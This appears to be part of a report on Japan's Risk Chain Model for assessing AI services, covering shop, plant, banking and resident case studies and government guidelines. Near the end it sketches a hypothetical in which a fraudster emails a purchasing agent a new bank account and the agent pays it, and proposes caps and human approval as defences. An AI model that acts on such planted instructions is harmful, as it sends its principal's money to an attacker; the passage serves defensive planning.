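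The risk chain for a shopper who cannot correct a wrong bill begins with Company X, which makes the model output the items it has recognized (interpretability). Company J's IT department logs the customer and the purchase (traceability). The convenience store division then shows the items to the shopper (transparency), sets out the list and the correction function clearly (understandability), and makes the function simple to operate (usability). The display should lead the shopper to notice the mistake (awareness) and correct it (self-defence). A remote support team helps anyone who fails to correct the bill (correspondence).

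This correction function is also the weak point in another risk chain, in which customers use it to pay less. In response, Company J warns shoppers that it monitors corrections, checks the logs and bills offenders later. The two risks fall under different objectives, customer satisfaction and profit, so a team working from a list might make corrections easier without noticing that this also makes cheating easier.

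A shopper will probably correct the bill if the AI charges for two drinks instead of one, but gains by keeping quiet if it misses a drink. Company J would not catch the missed drink by monitoring corrections, because a shopper who keeps quiet makes none. Stocktaking could reveal the loss, but not who caused it.

The same gap affects age checks. The check starts when someone picks up an age-restricted product, so the AI has to recognize the product first. If it mistakes a can of beer for lemonade, no check starts, and a minor is unlikely to report the error. Internal auditors review such sales afterwards, including those where the AI misrecognized the product, and Company J can ban customers or have the model retrained. The stores delete their data after three months, so the auditors have to finish their review before then. The study group does not explain how the system would establish a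 customer's age once the check starts.

The unstaffed shop depends on many people. The convenience store division sets the targets, monitors the model and reviews corrections. Company X and Company J's AI developers are responsible for the model and its training data, customer service handles enquiries and remote help, and the legal department bills dishonest shoppers. Shoppers have to buy honestly, use the correction function, and go to a self-checkout if the system loses track of them. Store staff still clean, manage the stock and take over if the AI's performance collapses and retraining takes too long. Taking over will be hard in a remote area where the shop has no staff on site.

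### Guidance for plant operators (Case 11)

The user in the last case is a professional. Company A, an oil company, must periodically switch its plant from one raw material to another, a difficult operation that its operators carry out by hand. Company B, an engineering firm, provides an AI that recommends settings, and a contractor, Company C, helps build the model. The study group assessed this as a typical case, according to the Case 11 volume of the University of Tokyo's *Risk Assessment & Control Coordination for AI services* (2022). Chiyoda Corporation, a Japanese engineering company, helped the group but did not assess the case itself. The details come from a use case of the AI Business Promotion Consortium, one of the study group's partners.

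Company B asked veteran operators what makes a good changeover and turned their criteria into an evaluation function, a formula that combines criteria such as short operating time and small losses into one score. The AI learned to score well by trial and error in a simulation of the plant. In real operation, it reads live data and displays settings in the control room only if they score at least as well as the veterans'. The operators decide whether to use them.

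The company wants to lose less time, train new operators and change materials safely, besides meeting its social responsibility. The scenarios with chains include raw materials that differ from those in training, noisy sensor data, abnormal settings and questions from quality auditors. In another, operators do not understand the basis of the AI's decisions, come to rely on it and cannot correct its errors. The chain for that scenario runs as follows:

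1. Interpretability: Companies B and C make the model output the basis for its judgement.
2. Understandability: Company B presents this basis and past records in a form that operators can easily follow.
3. User responsibility: the operators understand that they have the final authority.
4. Expectation: they know how accurate the model is.
5. User ability: they receive training in the necessary knowledge and skills.
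6. Awareness: they find the places where the AI seems to be wrong.
7. Proper use: they judge the settings correctly.

Five of the seven controls fall to the operators, but they can hardly find the AI's errors unless Companies B and C have first supplied the basis for its advice. A list with "over-reliance on AI" as an entry would not show this dependence. Matsumoto and Ema designed the model for situations like this one, which involves three separate firms.

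Control 6 looks doubtful. The study group states in its description of the system that it outputs no evidence for its recommendations, so the first two controls call for something the system does not yet have. They may be planned additions, since the exercise is meant to find missing controls. Even then, an operator would have to judge whether a surprising recommendation was a mistake or an improvement, because the AI is supposed to find better settings than the veterans do. An experienced operator might be able to tell, but Company A wants the service partly because it is running out of experienced operators, and new operators are supposed to learn from the AI while also catching its errors.

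The chain for abnormal settings is more convincing. Company B and the operators agree in advance which values are acceptable, and the system automatically corrects any recommendation outside them, then records and displays the correction. The model doesn't need to explain its recommendations, and because people set the limits, the check can still work when the model fails. It cannot catch a recommendation that is wrong but within the limits.

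Company C has four duties, including providing a robust model and the automatic correction. Company B maintains the sensors, keeps the logs, tests new versions of the model and agrees changes with the operators. The operators have eight duties, including making the final decision and switching to manual operation when the AI fails. The scenario in which they lack the emergency training to deal with a breakdown has no risk chain. The study group also marks the service as having no safety risk, although one of the service's objectives is to change materials safely. Manual operation requires the skills that Company A is losing, so it would be wise to agree the limits and train the newcomers while some veterans are still there.

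## Who has used the model, and its place in Japanese AI policy

According to the University of Tokyo, the study group it runs with Deloitte Tohmatsu Risk Services also receives case studies and other support from the technology company NEC and the AI Business Promotion Consortium, an industry association. Trainees at NEC, residents of a district near Tokyo and a master's student have also used the model and left detailed accounts. None of these three exercises dealt with an AI service already in operation.

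### NEC's training programme

NEC and the university began applying the model to several of NEC's own cases in 2020. According to the Institute for Future Initiatives, Hirohiko Ito, who coordinates NEC's research with universities, described two difficulties at the December 2022 webinar. Much of the knowledge about running an AI service existed only in individual employees' heads, and people in different positions disagreed about which risks mattered and what to do about them. Ito thought drawing risk chains as a group might help with both, so NEC tried the model as a training exercise. In September 2021, members of the NEC Academy for AI, the company's training scheme, analysed the unstaffed shop and gave favourable feedback.

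The main trial ran from April to July 2022. In *Case Study of Human Resources Development for AI Risk Management Using RCModel* (2024), Hirohiko Ito and his colleague Chihiro Ito describe four workshops for four students on the academy's one-year course. Two bank employees, from Sumitomo Mitsui Trust Bank and Hachijuni Bank, analysed an imaginary AI that helps screen mortgage applications. The other team, the pair from Daikin, analysed the air-conditioner maintenance service. Each team presented its work to the other team and to Matsumoto and Ema, then improved it.

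The bank team put two scenarios, an AI that nobody can explain and unfair decisions, into a single chain:

1. The provider settles who is responsible and what fairness and explainability require.
2. On the system side, the team wanted to preserve the distribution of the training data, watch for changes in the basis of the AI's judgements and detect abnormal ones.
3. The provider compares the results with what it expected, sets up internal audits and checks its understanding with outside bodies such as the Financial Services Agency, Japan's financial regulator.
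4. The loan examiners report whether the AI's judgements seem valid.
5. If necessary, the provider retrains the model.

Someone who had never worked in a bank might not have thought of consulting the regulator. NEC hoped to write down this kind of trade knowledge.

NEC evaluated the programme by interviewing the students and mentors afterwards. The two Itos conclude that the model helps people notice risks they would otherwise miss and shows them why the parties have to divide the work. Both conclusions are plausible, but NEC had no comparison group that discussed the same services without the model. Four people who spend three months discussing a service with two specialists would probably notice new risks using any sensible method.

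A team can fill in all three layers of the diagram while knowing only one of them well, and some participants said whose expertise was missing. One Daikin employee said that he and his teammate both knew the users' side well and could have gone deeper with an AI developer present. The Hachijuni employee wanted to add the views of branch managers, system administrators and internal auditors.

At the webinar, Makoto Koizumi of the Digital Literacy Promotion Council (デジタルリテラシー推進協議会) pointed out that the exercise examines risks, but a company also has to spell out the benefits before it will adopt an AI. Matsumoto agreed, saying that although the model starts from values and objectives, a team still needs to work out who will benefit, on what budget and for how many years. Another speaker, Hirohiko Ito, asked how much analysis a business can realistically do.

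None of this was an independent test. The evaluators work for NEC, which ran the programme and supports the study group, and the model's developers took part in the discussions.

### Residents and AI cameras

From May to September 2022, 13 residents, workers and students used the model in Kashiwa-no-ha, a district of Kashiwa City in Chiba Prefecture. They met at a living lab, where citizens help develop new services for their area. After three days of introduction, they formed three groups, and each designed and prototyped a service based on AI cameras. One service would recommend dog-walking routes that avoid people who dislike dogs, another would map how lively local events were, and the third would display good and bad points of the district on public screens.

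To draw the chains, group members played the parts of the AI system, the service provider and the user. The organisers gave them 47 cards with possible controls from the published cases, and the groups wrote any new ideas on sticky notes. Researchers and other specialists joined the discussions.

| Service | Risk scenarios | Example of a risk | Control that was not on the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
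| Dog-walking routes | 5 | The service divides dog owners from other residents | Owners register a dog's breed and allergies |
| Event map | 9 | People feel forced to attend events | The provider sets a maximum crowd size for each place |
| Public screens | 6 | Posts turn into personal attacks | The provider words the output neutrally |

Residents and specialists noticed different risks. Residents worried about noise and crowding near their homes and about their private lives becoming visible. A data scientist raised a risk that few laypeople would know about: someone could make a rival's event look dull by adding noise, invisible to the human eye, to the camera images.

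The evaluation was qualitative, and the evaluator belongs to the university project that developed the model. Members of the model's research team also advised the groups. None of the 20 scenarios concerned transparency, but several of the controls did, so the evaluator judged the coverage comprehensive. That judgment is generous, since the cards may have suggested those controls to people who had not thought of the risk. The evaluator acknowledges that people who volunteer for a living lab tend to be unusually motivated and well informed, and that the cost of the controls could make a service hard to sustain.

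The exercise shows that people without technical training can use the diagram when they have help. It also included people whom a service would affect. In the recruitment and reoffending cases, such people had no duties or remedies.

### A version for data services

Arisa Morozumi, a master's student at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, adapted the model in her project report, *データを活用したビジネスにおけるリスクマネジメント手法の考察* (2021), for services that combine data from many sources, whether or not they use AI. She replaced the AI system with a data platform and gave data providers their own group of factors, such as leaks, contract terms and the ownership of rights. She also added factors for legal protection (including copyright) and relevant laws to the platform and provider layers.

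Morozumi tried this version on two "super city" plans published by Japan's Cabinet Office. City A wanted volunteer taxis and electronic payments to help elderly people get to hospital. She identified 16 risk scenarios and drew them all in one diagram, which she found hard to read because the arrows overlapped so much. The order of the risks also depended on whether she took the point of view of the business, the technology or the user.

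For City B, which planned services for tourists, she therefore changed the procedure. She split the risks into 45 smaller scenarios and drew a separate diagram for each of the city's three objectives. Every line now ran from data provider to platform, then to service provider and user, following the data rather than the order in which a risk appears. She gave priority to the factors with the most arrows and to a few others that she considered too serious to leave untreated.

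Morozumi expected this count of arrows to make the results depend less on the analyst. It may not, because an analyst who splits one scenario into three can triple the arrows at a factor without changing the risk. She recognises that many arrows do not necessarily mean high priority, and that someone would have to compare the results with a real business.

Her work has no apparent tie to the model's developers, which makes it the most independent of the three uses. However, she adapted the model rather than testing the original. Her trouble deciding where a line should go for City A is still useful evidence, because she was working alone from the published guide.

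### Voluntary guidance

The Japanese government has mostly relied on guidance that companies adapt to their own risks. A timeline in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (2024), by Yusuke Iino of the economy ministry, begins with the communications ministry's 2017 guidelines for AI development. The Cabinet Office's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI followed in March 2019, and the communications ministry's AI Utilization Guidelines that August. Matsumoto and Ema drew the factors of their model from ten documents, including the AI Utilization Guidelines.

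On 9 July 2021, a month after Guide Ver 1.0, the economy ministry published *AI原則実践のためのガバナンス・ガイドライン ver. 1.0*, its governance guidelines for putting the 2019 principles into practice. The guidelines set 21 action targets for companies whose AI could do more than minor harm, and give hypothetical examples that companies are free to adopt, change or ignore. They have no legal force, and the ministry warns that following them does not guarantee compliance with the law. It issued a revised version in January 2022.

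The two ministries then published joint AI Guidelines for Business. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) dates version 1.0 to 19 April 2024, version 1.01 to 22 November 2024 and version 1.1 to 28 March 2025. Version 1.2 followed in March 2026. In 2025 Japan also passed a law to promote AI development and use. It lets the government investigate harm and give companies guidance, but it has no penalties for companies that manage AI risks badly and does not prescribe a method of risk assessment. Companies can therefore use the Risk Chain Model, but no law requires them to.

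### Does the government recommend the model?

Neither "リスクチェーンモデル" nor "RCModel" appears in the economy ministry's 2021 guidelines or their annexes. This is probably not due to a lack of contact with people who knew the model, since Matsumoto took part in a consultation on the draft, and the ministry interviewed staff at Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu, NEC, Chiyoda and the AI Business Promotion Consortium. Toshiya Watanabe, a professor at the Institute for Future Initiatives, chaired the expert panel. The ministry does name several other practical aids, including a national research institute's quality guideline for machine learning and Google's model cards, which summarise how a model performs.

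Some of the ministry's ideas are close to those of Matsumoto and Ema. It wants developers, operators and data providers to divide the work of handling an AI's uncertainty in the way that minimises overall harm. In one of its examples, a developer teaches its customer how to recognise falling quality, because only the customer sees the system at work every day. A risk chain would be a natural way to plan this division of work. But many people were thinking about shared responsibility at the time, so the resemblance does not show that the ministry took the idea from the model.

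The communications ministry's 2024 example for the AI Guidelines for Business is more directly connected to the model, because it covers the same recruitment service as Case 01. This overlap suggests that officials found the case useful. The example does not oblige companies to draw risk chains, since the guidelines are voluntary.

The 2021 guidelines also include a procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with an AI project, which the model's five steps lack. Under action target 3-1, a company identifies where its AI departs from the company's own goals, estimates the harm and judges whether accepting it is reasonable. If it is not, the company must reconsider how it develops or operates the AI, and someone not directly involved in that work should take part. The ministry mentions a policy of not developing AI at all, but considers it wrong to stop a project merely because some departure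 exists. A team could use risk chains to find the possible harms and then follow this procedure.

### Layers and roles

The guidelines classify companies by their role, while the Risk Chain Model classifies the places where a risk can arise. The two sets of categories only partly overlap.

| Party | Risk Chain Model | 2021 governance guidelines | AI Guidelines for Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that builds the AI | No layer of its own; does much of the work in the AI system layer | Developer | Developer |
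| Company that runs the service | Service provider | Operator | Provider |
| Employee who acts on the output | User | Part of the operator or user company | Part of the business user |
| Consumer | User, with duties of their own | User, with no action targets | Non-business user, outside the scope |
| Outside supplier of data | No layer of its own | Data provider, with action targets | Outside the scope |

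In the loan case, the loan department is part of the service provider and the loan officers are users, though both work for the same bank. Under the 2021 guidelines, the bank would simply be the operator. The model is therefore better suited to dividing work within a company. The guidelines are clearer about a developer's responsibilities to a separate company that runs its system, and the 2021 version also sets out what a data provider should disclose, such as how it collected and labelled the data.

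The economy ministry wants operators to explain possible problems to consumers and give them a contact point, but it assigns consumers no tasks. The RCModel can include controls that consumers carry out, such as correcting a bill in an unstaffed shop. This is realistic where a service depends on its users, but it also lets a provider shift work onto them.

### Generative AI and agents

The government has revised its business guidelines three times since 2024, but in January 2026 the University of Tokyo's project page still offered Ver 1.0 of the model's guide and listed no case later than April 2022. None of the published cases is about a chatbot or an AI agent.

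Many of the 38 factors still apply to generative AI, but others are harder to use. The Japanese name for "accuracy" means predictive performance, which a bank can measure by checking whether borrowers repay. A summary or a piece of advice often has no single correct answer to compare it with. A company that rents a model from another firm usually cannot inspect the model's training data, so it has little control over data balance. The RCModel also has no factor for copyright, which Morozumi had to add for her data services.

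AI agents raise further problems. In *AIエージェントの実用化に向けた論点の整理* (2026), Takafumi Matsushita of the Japanese association JIPDEC describes them as systems that take a goal, plan how to reach it themselves and carry out the plan in many steps using outside tools. An agent may search the web, arrange a schedule and complete a purchase, while the person receives only the result.

| Feature of an agent | Factors that help | What they leave out |
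|---|---|---|
| Makes its own plan | Expectation, consensus, interpretability | Whether the plan matches what the person meant |
| Uses outside tools | Connectivity, confidentiality, accessibility | What the agent itself may do; accessibility covers the permissions of people |
| Acts over many steps | Traceability, process integrity, controllability | Which steps need approval, and which cannot be undone |
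| Deals with other agents | Connectivity, auditability | Errors that spread from one agent to another |

Suppose a company lets an agent order spare parts. A fraudster posing as a supplier emails the agent a new bank account number, and the agent sends a payment to that account. A team could draw a useful chain for this risk with the existing factors. Robustness covers resistance to misleading input, connectivity covers the link to the payment system, and traceability covers the record of each step. Under correspondence, an employee could phone the supplier to confirm the new account.

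In the recruitment, loan and plant cases, a person considers the AI's output before acting on it, so human autonomy and proper use can stop a mistake. But the employee who supervises the purchasing agent may see only a completed order. To be useful, the employee's check has to come before the payment, and the chain has no standard place for it.

The limits agreed in advance in the plant case are a better precedent. The company could similarly cap the agent's payments and block transfers to new accounts until an employee approves them. With the current factors, a team might put this control under process integrity, which includes handling abnormal output. A separate factor for the agent's own permissions would be clearer. Anyone can add one, because Matsumoto and Ema released their 2020 proposal under a Creative Commons licence that allows adaptation.
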